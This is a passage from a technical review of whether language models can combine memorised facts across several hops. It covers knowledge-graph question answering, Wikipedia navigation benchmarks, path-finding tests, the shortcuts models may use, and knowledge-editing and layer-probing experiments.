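| Both | 73.5% | 89.0% |

On these figures, the triples the model wrote from memory helped nearly as much as the graph did. Adding the graph to these triples still raised scores by 9 points on CWQ and 6 on WebQSP. If models knew only the relations, the triples could not have helped this much.

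On SimpleQuestions, a one-hop test, writing triples raised the score from 23% to 60%, the largest gain on one-hop questions described so far. When Liu and colleagues asked a later version of the same model to reason step by step, its score stayed at 59% on WebQSP and rose only from 37% to 40% on CWQ. The experiments on factual priming suggest that listing relevant facts may work better than a general instruction to reason, but such a large difference needs an independent test.

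Many systems that combine a model with a graph let the model answer unaided when the search fails, so their scores can also hide how much comes from memory. Liu and colleagues measured how often three systems based on GPT-4.1-mini found their answer through a path in the graph. Think-on-Graph, an earlier system that chooses entities one hop at a time, did so for only 30% of CWQ questions. Their own system, which chains relations first and looks up the entities afterwards, did so for 77%.

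The relations-first system also answered more CWQ questions correctly, 60% against 47%. However, at each hop the model chose from relations that the program had found in the graph, rather than planning from memory, and it could go back and try another chain if the first failed.

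## Finding a path between two given entities

In most of the tests so far, the model received the relations to follow, or at least hints about them. In path finding, it receives only the two entities, such as "Superstition" and Lula, and must choose a chain of relations before following it.

Models' skill at following stated chains seems to transfer only partly to finding a path between two entities. They usually choose sensible intermediate entities, but when they work from memory they often connect these with links that don't exist. They also lose track of long paths, even when the links are provided.

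### Why choosing a chain requires search

In path finding, a hop can be true without bringing the model closer to the target, unlike on a stated chain, where every correct hop does. For example, "Superstition" is a funk song, came out in 1972, and appears on the album *Talking Book*, but none of these facts leads directly to Lula. The model has to choose among true facts by where they lead, which it can only work out by recalling more facts.

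Search means trying continuations, dropping those that fail and returning to an earlier point. The number of routes multiplies with every hop, as the branching calculation showed. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025) treats navigation through a small extract of Wikipedia, with 4,604 articles and 119,882 links (about 26 per article), as a shortest-path problem. A program that holds the whole graph can solve this by listing every article one step away, then every article two steps away, until it reaches the target. A language model could in principle write out the same search from memory, but it would have to recall each article's links correctly, and the list would soon grow to thousands of names.

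A path can be much easier to find by starting from its far end. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) uses an artificial graph called a path-star, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one central node. A searcher starting at the centre must pick the branch that leads to the given end point at the first step, with nothing nearby to mark it. Working backwards from the end point requires no choices, because each node has only one node before it.

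Lula is a similar case. She is best known as Stevie Wonder's mother, so a search that starts from her has few links to follow. But it requires recalling that fact from mother to son, the less familiar direction, which is hard for models without written reasoning. Starting from her may therefore make the search easier but the recall harder.

### Wikipedia with the links hidden

In the WikiGame, players start on one Wikipedia page and try to reach another by clicking links. The pages and links form a graph that is simpler than a knowledge graph because the links have no named relations.

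Margiotta, Croce and Basili (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia Graph Navigation*, collected about 4,000 games from a public website and chose 120 pairs of start and goal pages, 30 in each of four difficulty bands. They set the bands by the share of human players who finished a game: medium (50–75%), hard (25–50%), very hard (1–25%) and "impossible" (0%).

Each model played every game in three ways. In one, it saw only the two titles and wrote a whole path at once. In another, it also explained each click before giving the path. In the third, it saw the links on the current page, picked one, and then saw the links on the next page. Only the first two test memory. These are the success rates for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025:

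| Difficulty | Links hidden | Links hidden, with explanations | Links shown | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 57% | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| Hard | 20% | 23% | 90% | 34% |
| Very hard | 3% | 13% | 90% | 15% |
| Impossible | 3% | 3% | 80% | 0% |

Each band had 30 games, so 3% is a single game. GPT-4.1 matched the human players on medium games even though they could see the links and it could not. Margiotta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned much of Wikipedia's structure in training.

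That is plausible, but GPT-4.1's successful paths on medium games averaged only about three steps. If a path has three links and each is right independently of the others, a 57% success rate implies that about 83% of single links are right (0.83³ ≈ 0.57). A model can therefore get most links right and still fail on nearly half of paths this short.

The smaller models show that recalling links and choosing among visible ones are partly separate skills. Here are the games each model solved, out of 120:

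| Model | Links hidden | Links hidden, with explanations | Links shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 29 | 108 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24 | 22 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 14 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 10 | 11 |

GPT-4.1-mini did almost as well as GPT-4.1 from memory, and much better than GPT-4o-mini, but it did worse than both when shown the links. All 55 of its failures in that condition included a move to a page that was not on the list, so it seems to have relied on remembered links instead of the ones listed. Llama made such a move in 101 of its 109 failures, which may be why showing it the links didn't help.

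Across the five models, explaining each click raised the number of games solved only from 81 to 85 out of 600. Written steps helped far more when the question stated the chain, because they put the bridge entities into the text. In the WikiGame, the model had to write every page on the path even without explanations. The prompt asked it to say why it was choosing each link, which encourages it to defend one route rather than compare several. A good reason for a link also doesn't show that the link exists on Wikipedia.

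These five models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length, try alternatives and back out of mistakes. GPT-6 Astra can answer five-hop questions without writing out its reasoning, so current models would probably score higher with the links hidden, though following a stated chain is easier than finding a path.

### Invented links and invented pages

A path generated from memory can be wrong because it includes a page that doesn't exist or because two real pages on it aren't linked. Missing links were far more common. With the links hidden and no explanations, 94 of GPT-4.1's 120 paths had at least one missing link, and only 4 included a page that doesn't exist. Llama 3.1 8B invented the most pages, but even its paths had missing links more often (107 paths) than invented pages (31 paths).

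The models therefore knew what Wikipedia has articles about, but not which articles link to which. Their wrong links usually joined related subjects:

- From Germanium to Rock (geology), GPT-4o-mini went through Metalloid and Silicon. The article on silicon has no link to the one on rock.
- From Clock to Computing, GPT-4.1 went through Computer. The article on clocks mentions computers but doesn't link to them.
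- From Diesel engine to Electric charge, GPT-4o-mini went through Internal combustion engine and Electric vehicle. The last step has no link.

Silicon is a main ingredient of most rocks, so a knowledge graph could well contain a triple connecting the two. Margiotta and colleagues accept that some of the "invalid" links are reasonable connections that Wikipedia lacks. They give no count, so it is hard to say how much better the models would score if such links counted as valid.

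The WikiGame is therefore harsh in penalising a model for not knowing an editor's choice of links, much as a strict graph query penalises a model for not knowing Freebase's labels. But it is lenient in that the model never has to say how two pages are related, whereas a knowledge graph path has to name a true relation at each step. A link between pages doesn't state a relation, so it can't be false in the way that (Stevie Wonder, mother, Clara) is. GPT-4o-mini also tried to reach Computing from Measurement, and almost any two subjects are associated at least that loosely.

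### Asking for many paths at once

The CREATE benchmark from Wadhwa and colleagues requires named relations. Its 931 questions cover people, genes and drugs, and the model answers each from memory with as many different paths as it can find.

The researchers built each question from two members of a small group in Wikidata, such as the Formula One drivers Sebastian Vettel and Max Verstappen, who both drove for Scuderia Toro Rosso. They added a fact about one of them, here that Verstappen's partner is Kelly Piquet. The question asks how Vettel connects to someone who is or has been Piquet's partner. This method guarantees that at least one path exists, but any true path counts. The model chooses its own names for the relations, so it doesn't have to know Wikidata's labels.

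If every true path counted equally, a model could score well by observing that two people are both European. The benchmark therefore measures how specific each triple is. For a triple (e₁, r, e₂), it estimates how many entities could replace e₁ and how many could replace e₂ with the triple still true, and takes the larger number:

| Entities that would fit | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 5 |
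| More than 10, under 100 | 4 |
| 100 to 499 | 3 |
| 500 to 4,999 | 2 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 |

A path's quality is the specificity of its least specific triple, or zero if any triple is false, so one vague triple gives the whole path a low score.

The total score, called creative utility, rewards a set of good paths that differ from each other:

s = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻¹ · f(uᵢ) · dᵢ

Here f(uᵢ) is the quality of the i-th path, and dᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much that path differs from the most similar one already counted. The first path gets d = 1. When the factor γ, called patience, is below 1, later paths count for less. The paths are ordered to give the highest total, and a program approximates this order by picking the best remaining path at each step.

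Two of the benchmark's sample paths connect the director Christopher Nolan with the screenwriter Lisa Joy. The shorter path uses the relations "sibling" and "spouse", since Joy is married to Nolan's brother Jonathan. The longer path goes from Nolan to the Dark Knight films, which he directed, then to Jonathan, their screenwriter, and then to Joy, Jonathan's wife.

Suppose the shorter path has quality 5, since people have few siblings and spouses, and the longer path has quality 4, since Nolan has directed more than ten films. The difference between them is 0.77. With γ = 0.9, the pair scores 5 + 0.9 × 4 × 0.77 ≈ 7.8. A third path that only changed "sibling" to "brother" would add almost nothing. One that relied on a shared nationality would have quality 1 and add at most 0.9² × 1 ≈ 0.8. A path with a false triple would add nothing, even if it were original.

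### How many of the paths are true

Models can produce long, true paths this way. One connects the French director Jean-Pierre Jeunet with a European Film Award nomination for animation. It goes from Jeunet to his film *Micmacs*, to the actress Yolande Moreau, to the cartoon *Mia and the Migoo*, in which she voiced a character, and then to the nomination. The model itself had to choose every relation except the last.

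In the March 2026 version of the study, GPT-5 gave an average of 18.8 valid and true paths per question and Gemini 3 Pro gave 6.0. GPT-5 wrote about 19,000 tokens per question and Gemini about 1,800, so GPT-5 used nearly eleven times as much text to find about three times as many paths. Some of the extra text probably comes from the search itself, since the easy connections come first and later ones take more searching.

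Many of the models' paths were false. GPT-5 averaged 30.2 structurally valid paths, of which about 62% passed the fact check. Gemini averaged 14.5, of which about 42% passed. The judge, the language model gpt-oss-120b, accepted 87% of GPT-5's individual triples and 77% of Gemini's. A typical CREATE path has about three triples, and three independent triples would all pass 66% of the time at GPT-5's rate (0.87³) and 46% at Gemini's. The actual pass rates for paths are close to these figures, so errors seem to build up along a path the model has chosen much as they do along a stated one.

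Requiring every triple to be true also changes which model scores best. The first column below counts all structurally valid paths, and the second counts only those with no false triples.

| Model | Score, truth ignored | Score, truth enforced | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.7 | 10.7 | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 14.2 | 8.6 | 77% |
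| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 73% |

The second column comes from a sample of 165 questions, so only the rough size of each drop is informative. Excluding false paths moves the lead from Gemini to GPT-5. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 17.9 when false paths counted, higher than GPT-5. A model that writes whatever sounds right can produce varied and specific connections with very little computation.

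The judge makes mistakes too, mostly by rejecting true triples. One of the researchers checked 346 triples by hand with a web search. The judge had rejected 94% of the false triples but also 23% of the true ones, and nearly half of the triples it rejected were true. One of its outputs, for example, wrongly stated that there was no record of a musician named Rick McPhail. Many of these errors involved obscure entities, which unusual paths are likely to pass through.

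The models therefore probably found more true paths than the counts show. It is hard to say how many more, because the judge cannot be equally strict with every model: it accepted 77% of true triples in the hand-checked sample, but 87% of everything GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5 stayed ahead of Gemini with two other judges, though by a smaller margin.

### What the search looks like

The written reasoning of open models shows where path finding fails. Qwen3-32B had to connect the actor David Koechner with someone born in Newport Beach, California. It quickly settled on a sensible plan to find a co-star born there. It then listed actors from Koechner's films, but for each one it either failed to recall a birthplace or gave one elsewhere. It ended up with outlines such as "co-star X, born in Newport Beach" but no actor to replace X.

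People who want the model to plan the path and the graph to fill in the names would expect this pattern. The model had a usable relation path but lacked the bridge entity. It could try to recall where a given actor was born, but that helps only if it has already generated the right actor's name. Trying to recall who was born in Newport Beach would be more direct, and gpt-oss-120b did try this. It proposed Michael Clarke Duncan, recalled that he was born in Chicago, and moved on to other names. Wadhwa and colleagues also found that models kept returning to entities they had already considered, which wastes much of their reasoning.

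More reasoning does not reliably improve scores. On the sample of 165 questions, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 6.8 at low effort to 8.6 at medium and 10.2 at high, but a larger reasoning budget made little or no difference for gpt-oss-120b. Telling a model to be creative also had little effect. Asking again for different paths, or running the question several times and pooling the answers, worked better but took more computation.

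In an updated version of the study, which adds newer models, GPT-5.5 scored highest, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.7 did poorly, apparently because it stopped reasoning too soon to find many paths. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, partly because it tended not to write anything that might be false. A low score on CREATE can therefore reflect caution or short reasoning rather than poor memory.

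### When the model can see the links

Gemini 3.1 came last on CREATE but first on a test that relies far less on memory. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models navigate a graph of 549,232 Wikipedia pages, with the links shown at each step. A model had 30 clicks to reach the target. Games were easy if the shortest route took 3 or 4 clicks, medium if it took 5 or 6, and hard if it took 7 or 8.

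| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0% | 54.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |

These results are much lower than GPT-4.1's 80% on "impossible" games, but the difficulty labels mean different things. Margiotta and colleagues sorted games by how many people finished them, and people can fail to finish a game that doesn't need a long route. When Ziomek and colleagues tested games from a daily WikiGame contest, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 won all of them, and people won 98.5%. Routes of seven or eight clicks are much longer than those most players ever face.

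The hard games are also somewhat easier than they sound, because the benchmark never shows more than 50 links. On pages with more, it keeps the 50 closest to the target, which removes many bad choices. Another version kept the best link and filled the rest of the list with random ones. With this change, GPT-5 Mini's scores hardly moved on easy and medium games, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on medium games fell from 53% to 33%.

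To separate knowledge from planning, Ziomek and colleagues also asked models whether one given page links to another. They used 1,000 pairs, a fifth of them directly linked. Some of the rest had a link only in the opposite direction, and others were two to four clicks apart. Among models without reasoning training, those that answered these questions better also won more games. Most reasoning models won more games than their link knowledge predicted, by up to 20 percentage points. The researchers call this difference the planning gap and suggest that reasoning training improves planning.

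The way knowledge was measured weakens that argument, because recognising that two named pages are linked is easier than recalling what a page links to. Written reasoning is known to help with recall, and a player has to guess which links the next page will offer, so part of the gap may come from better recall of links that aren't yet visible.

Success with visible links does not always require a plan, either. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) included players that cannot plan: embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At each step, the program opened the unvisited linked article whose summary was most similar to the target's. Many of these players did about as well as the largest open language models without reasoning.

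The language models in that study were all from 2024 or early 2025. The best of them, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, reached the target about as often as nine human players did over 109 games, but the people needed fewer steps. The number of extra steps the models took was distributed as if every step had the same chance of finishing the game, regardless of how many came before. The human games did not fit that pattern. Hickey and colleagues still see some signs of strategy in the larger language models, which often took more direct routes than the embedding models.

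*Constrained Wikigame* adds category constraints to the game to try to force the model to plan, since a memorised or shortest route may no longer be enough. It checks both whether the model reaches the target and whether its justification for each step is valid.

### Getting stuck

Stronger models do make plans. To get from Pierrefitte-sur-Aire, a small French commune, to the blood protein fibrin, Gemini 3 planned to go to France first and then through health care, medicine and blood. The researchers closely examined only 18 games for each model. Gemini 3 aimed for a broad, well-connected page such as France in 72% of its games, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 94%.

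Models run into trouble when their plan fails. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page on the Ionides, a family of art collectors in Britain. From the Parthenon page, it chose Athens as a route to the British Museum. Six steps later it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again for the same reason. It did not detect the loop until step 26, when it chose Ephesus instead and went on to win.

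Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of hard games and won only 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it did not revisit a page. Part of this difference arises because a failed game usually lasts all 30 steps, which leaves many more chances to revisit a page than a game that ends after eight. The models' written reasoning is better evidence that loops cause failure, because the models often wrote that they were going in circles and then made the same move again.

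Training Qwen 2.5 7B on single steps, with a reward for picking the link closest to the target, raised its success rate from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games but only from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones, and it still won no hard games. A model that usually picks a good next link will probably complete a short route, but on a long one it also has to recover from its mistakes, which single-step training gave it no chance to practice.

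A model working from memory has to recall the links as well as plan the route, and it has no list of links to help it correct mistakes. Gemini 3.1's 29% on hard games is therefore probably close to the most it could achieve on the same games with the links hidden.

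## Whether correct answers come from chaining or from shortcuts

A model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, so people who think models combine facts silently and people who doubt it can disagree about what the same answer proves.

### Three shortcuts

Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Johansson is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together. A model could answer correctly from that association without recalling the year.

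The model could also ignore Johansson altogether. The United States is a very common answer to questions that ask for a country, so a model that defaults to the most common answer of the right type will also get this question right.

In other questions, the wording itself suggests the bridge entity. A model asked for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located doesn't have to recall the university's location, because "Washington" already suggests the United States. The model still has to recall the anthem, so the two-hop question becomes close to a one-hop question.

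A model that answers the whole question correctly but gets one of the single hops wrong may have taken a shortcut. Liu and colleagues interpret such cases this way, and their experiments suggest that direct associations between question and answer have more influence in weaker models and on harder questions. But a model can also take a shortcut when it knows both hops, and this check would miss those cases.

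Opportunities for shortcuts are common. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 chains of two to four hops and counted how often the first and last entities appeared together in English Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America", from a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, appeared together 35,435 times, while Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, from a question about the head of state of Rivers's country, never did.

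These counts show only that a shortcut was available. Most text that mentions both Twitter and the United States has nothing to do with the CEO's citizenship, and a model may not learn a pairing it has seen only once or twice.

### A test without the shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all three shortcuts. They started from Wikidata and looked for pairs of facts that are each well known but that people rarely combine, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature.

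They left out several kinds of chain:

- chains whose ends obviously belong together, such as a novel, its main character and that character's creator;
- chains whose ends have another well-known connection, as Johansson and the United States do;
- chains that start from a name that reveals the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington;
- chains with very few possible answers, such as blood types, or with several correct ones, such as a person's children.

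This left about 100,000 questions. The team then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names. The remaining 7,232 questions make up a dataset called SOCRATES.

Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so the six collections are a stand-in for the models' training data. The team also searched Google for the same pairs. Models still did well on some types of question after this stricter filter.

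To catch guessing, Yang and colleagues also gave each model two versions of the question with information missing. One replaced the name with "the person", and the other removed the description of the year. If a model answered both the full question and either of these versions correctly, the question did not count for that model. The question also did not count if the model listed several candidates or wrote down the bridge entity.

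The score is the share of the remaining two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, among those where it also answers both single hops correctly. The compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong, so a score of 8% corresponds to a gap of 92%. The guessing filter makes the score slightly too low because it removes only correct answers. If a model worked out "the United States" from the two hops but would also have guessed it, the filter still removes that answer.

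### Countries and years

The team tested 41 models. The best two did very well on some questions and very badly on others when they had to answer immediately:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With written reasoning, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference.

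The overall scores are low mainly because the co-occurrence filter left an unbalanced set. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 go through a year and only 166 through a country. Most of the country questions ask for the national anthem or numerical country code of the country where a university is. The country scores are good evidence that models can chain facts silently, but only on a narrow range of paths.

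Some evidence from inside the model suggests that the country answers involve the bridge entity. The researchers took the internal state of Mistral 7B, a small open model, at the end of a description such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into a different prompt. The model then named the bridge entity more often for countries than for years. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a similar contrast in earlier work, where models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity when they chained facts but not when they took a shortcut.

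The best evidence against memorised pairings comes from a weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its developers published all of its training text in order, so the team could confirm that the first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. The team tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. In 110 cases, the model learned both single facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of those cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. The success rate was low, but memorised pairings can't explain the correct answers.

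Yang and colleagues suspect that countries work better because training text more often presents facts about countries together, or already combined. This fits Karmim and colleagues' finding that models combined facts only about people who had appeared in chained statements during training.

How often a bridge entity appears in text can't be the whole explanation, because a year such as 1984 appears in very many facts, both as an answer and as a starting point. This also weakens the suggestion that numbers make good bridge entities because they are common.

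The scores for years are probably out of date, though. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than older models on Greenblatt's questions, which were written with similar precautions and mostly have a number as the intermediate answer.

### How much shortcuts raise scores

For comparison, the team built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but none of the precautions. On average, models scored about three times as high on it.

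Shortcuts may not account for all of that difference. Famous people appear in more documents, so the co-occurrence filter probably removed many of the best-known names. The models could recall the single facts in both datasets, but they may have learned facts about less famous people less well, which would make those facts harder to combine.

The team also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap. For 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The share was 100% for questions about the capital of the celebrity's country, but only 21% for questions about that country's name in Urdu.

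Shortcuts don't undermine the finding that GPT-3 often failed to combine facts. They can only add right answers, so without them the measured gap would probably have been wider.

### The same world under invented names

Researchers can make a model's memorized facts useless instead of filtering out shortcuts. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) turns about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata into two matching sets of documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Dates change too, but the links between entities stay the same.

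The researchers then wrote 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions and 1,000 pairs of navigation tasks, in which a model clicks from one page to another. The results for GPT-5-mini were as follows, with F1 out of 100 for the questions and success rates for navigation:

| Task | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| Questions, one search for documents | 49.8 | 24.4 |
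| Questions, right documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Navigation, links only | 50.8% | 19.8% |
| Navigation, links and page text | 52.3% | 30.6% |

Without documents, the score for invented names has to be close to zero, because the model did not encounter names such as Caleb Ardent in training. The 21.4-point difference therefore measures how much the model's memory contributes. Balesni and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models on the invented facts before testing them.

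Replacing entity names with new ones doesn't show how the model uses the facts it has memorised. The new names make those single facts useless, along with any memorised pairing of first and last entity, so a model that chains facts and a model that relies on shortcuts would both drop to zero. The prompts also allowed written reasoning, so the scores don't directly show whether the model can chain facts without writing out the steps.

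The structure of the questions does not explain the low score from memory, because the model did as well with invented names as with real ones when it had the right documents. Some models did better with invented names, such as gpt-oss-20b, which rose from 66 to 77. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from what it is reading.

When models had to search for documents, they again did better with real names than with invented ones. Part of this advantage came from the search tool, which found 56% of the relevant documents for real names and 45% for invented ones.

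In the navigation tasks, even a model that can see every link benefits from memory. In 48% of its steps with real names, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one entity it had not seen on any page. While navigating to the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Models can still sometimes succeed with invented names because the names keep clues about each entity's type. A player can tell that the University of Metrovale is a university and probably has a link to Metrovale.

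### Questions that come with documents

Many reports of multi-hop ability rely on three older benchmarks, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which test whether a system can combine evidence from several texts. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the questions in the first two were produced using crowd workers and relations from knowledge bases. MuSiQue joins single-hop questions so that the answer to one becomes part of the next.

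A score with documents supplied is weak evidence about memory, because the documents contain the facts. A model with no stored facts about Stevie Wonder could read in one text that he sang "Superstition" and in another that Lula was his mother. It would have to join the two facts but not recall either. GPT-5-mini scored 90.1 with invented names, which shows that a model can score well without recalling the facts.

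Nor does a score with documents prove that the model used them. Khodadad and colleagues tested 13 models on HotpotQA's chemistry questions and on a new set of questions drawn from recent chemistry papers. These are the average scores:

| Questions | No documents | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, chemistry | 49% | 79% |
| New chemistry questions | 34% | 66% |

The models could answer about half of the HotpotQA questions from memory, probably because the questions come from Wikipedia, which the models had seen in training. MuSiQue's questions were meant to be unanswerable without the texts, but Gu and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B has an F1 score of over 26 without them.

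The scores without documents measure recall, but they include correct answers from both chaining and shortcuts. The new chemistry questions make shortcuts less likely because their sources are recent and each hop comes from a different text. But some of these questions have only one hop, so the 34% score doesn't measure multi-hop recall alone.

Written reasoning helped little on the new questions when models had no documents. Models that reason at length averaged 35%, and the others averaged 32%. With documents, the averages were 69% and 62%. This is consistent with the four-hop results described earlier, where written reasoning stopped helping once a model was missing most of the facts.

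### From one hop to two in a biomedical graph

*BioHopR* (2025) tests recall of facts from PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph. Its questions often have several right answers, since one drug can treat many diseases and one disease can involve many genes. From one-hop to two-hop questions, scores fell from 37.9% to 14.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 25.6% to 9.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

A drop of this size could occur even if the models had no special difficulty combining facts. If o3-mini had an independent 37.9% chance of getting each hop right, it would get both right 14.4% of the time, which is almost exactly its measured score. The same calculation gives 6.5% for Llama, which scored somewhat higher. Llama may have used some shortcuts, or it may have known both facts in some chains and neither in others. The scores can't distinguish these explanations because they include questions whose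 single hops the model didn't know.

The o3-mini figure also needs caution. *BioHopR* reports the same two-hop score for three OpenAI models, and its results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini match on every type of two-hop relation. Different models are very unlikely to match this exactly, so the reported results may contain an error. The drop for Llama is more reliable evidence.

### Changing a fact in the middle of a chain

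A more direct way to look for shortcuts is to change one fact inside the model and see whether multi-hop answers that depend on it also change. Knowledge editing changes the fact by adjusting a small part of the model's weights. Suppose researchers edit a model to say that Michael Jackson sang "Superstition". If the model answers by chaining, it should now name Katherine Jackson when asked who the mother of the song's singer is.

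If the model gives Michael Jackson as the singer and Katherine as his mother, but still answers "Lula" to the two-hop question, that answer can't have come through the edited fact. It must come from something else in the weights that the edit did not change, most likely a stored pairing of the song with Lula.

Ju and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, two older models. They tested three editing methods on their 3,000 chains from *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark that tests edits with multi-hop questions, and asked each question in three wordings. For 15–24% of chains, depending on the model and editing method, the model gave the old answer at least once even though it gave all the edited single facts correctly. When it gave the old answer all three times, the chain's first and last entities tended to appear together more often in Wikipedia, as one would expect if the model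 had memorised the pairing.

Old answers were less common than other wrong answers. In 39–58% of chains, the model got the single facts right but gave an answer that was neither the old one nor the new one. A memorised pairing doesn't explain those failures. The model may have been unable to combine the facts, or the edit may have damaged it.

The team also tried to erase the shortcuts by setting to zero the neurons that contributed most to the chained answer, for chains whose ends appeared together more than ten times. In LLaMA-2, this reduced the share of chains for which the model gave an old answer from 29–32% to 21–25%. But the share with at least one correct new answer changed by less than three percentage points, and with one editing method it fell. Removing the old answer rarely led the model to chain the new facts. The neurons might also have been part of ordinary chaining through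 the old facts, so the experiment doesn't prove that they stored a direct pairing.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) offers a different explanation for why edited models still give old answers to multi-hop questions. On this account, a model recalls a fact in its early layers when the question names the entity, but in later layers when the fact is the second hop of a chain. Common editing methods change only the early layers. After an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain, a model answers Hartford when asked directly. If the question only describes Spain, the model still chains the two facts, but it answers Madrid because the later layers hold an unedited copy of the second fact.

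If the model pairs the first and last entity directly, edits to either hop should fail to change the chained answer, whereas an unedited copy of the fact in the later layers should interfere only with edits to the second hop. *Locate-then-edit* found that edits to the first hop carried over to chained answers but edits to the second did not.

*CaKE* (2025) found the same difference with ROME, which edits earlier layers, and the opposite with WISE, which edits later ones. A memorised pairing would not produce this reversal. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore proposes writing each new fact into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th, so that a copy is available wherever the chain needs it.

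Each explanation may be right for different chains. The link with co-occurrence suggests that some answers are memorised whole, and the effect of depth suggests that others come from a second copy of a single fact. Johnston and colleagues' small models also seemed to store each fact twice, once for each position in a two-hop chain.

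## Whether the failure lies in the architecture or in the training

A model can store both facts in a chain and still get the two-hop question wrong when no shortcut is available. One possible cause is the architecture, because text passes through a fixed stack of layers and cannot return to an earlier one. Another is the training data, which may contain too few chains to learn from. Experiments on small models suggest that both causes contribute. An ordinary model needs a second copy of a fact in its later layers to use it as the second hop, and it builds that copy only if training rewards doing so.

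### Reaching the second fact too late

Suppose a model has to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" immediately. On the layer account, it does so in three steps:

1. At the word "Superstition", early layers work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder.
2. Middle layers carry this result to the end of the prompt.
3. Later layers combine it with "mother" to recall Lula.

The weak point is the second step, recalling that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. When a prompt names Wonder, the model can retrieve this fact in its early layers. In the two-hop question, it identifies him only after those layers have run, so it can't retrieve the fact unless later layers also store it.

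Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these steps in six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. For each model, they dropped the questions it could still answer with the starting entity or the first relation deleted, since those answers probably came from shortcuts.

Researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find where each entity appears. They copied internal states from each layer into a different prompt and had the model describe them. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 of the model's 40, and the final answer around layer 17.

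Biran and colleagues then tried to repair failures by "back-patching". They took the internal state from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. Depending on the model and the position in the prompt, this corrected the answers to 32–66% of the questions that the model had got wrong despite having learned both facts.

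These models evidently had knowledge that a single pass failed to bring out. But a repair counted as a success if any pairing of a later layer with an earlier one worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve without knowing the answer in advance. Late recognition of the bridge entity also doesn't explain every failure. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared at a later layer on average in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

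### Grokking and the second copy of a fact

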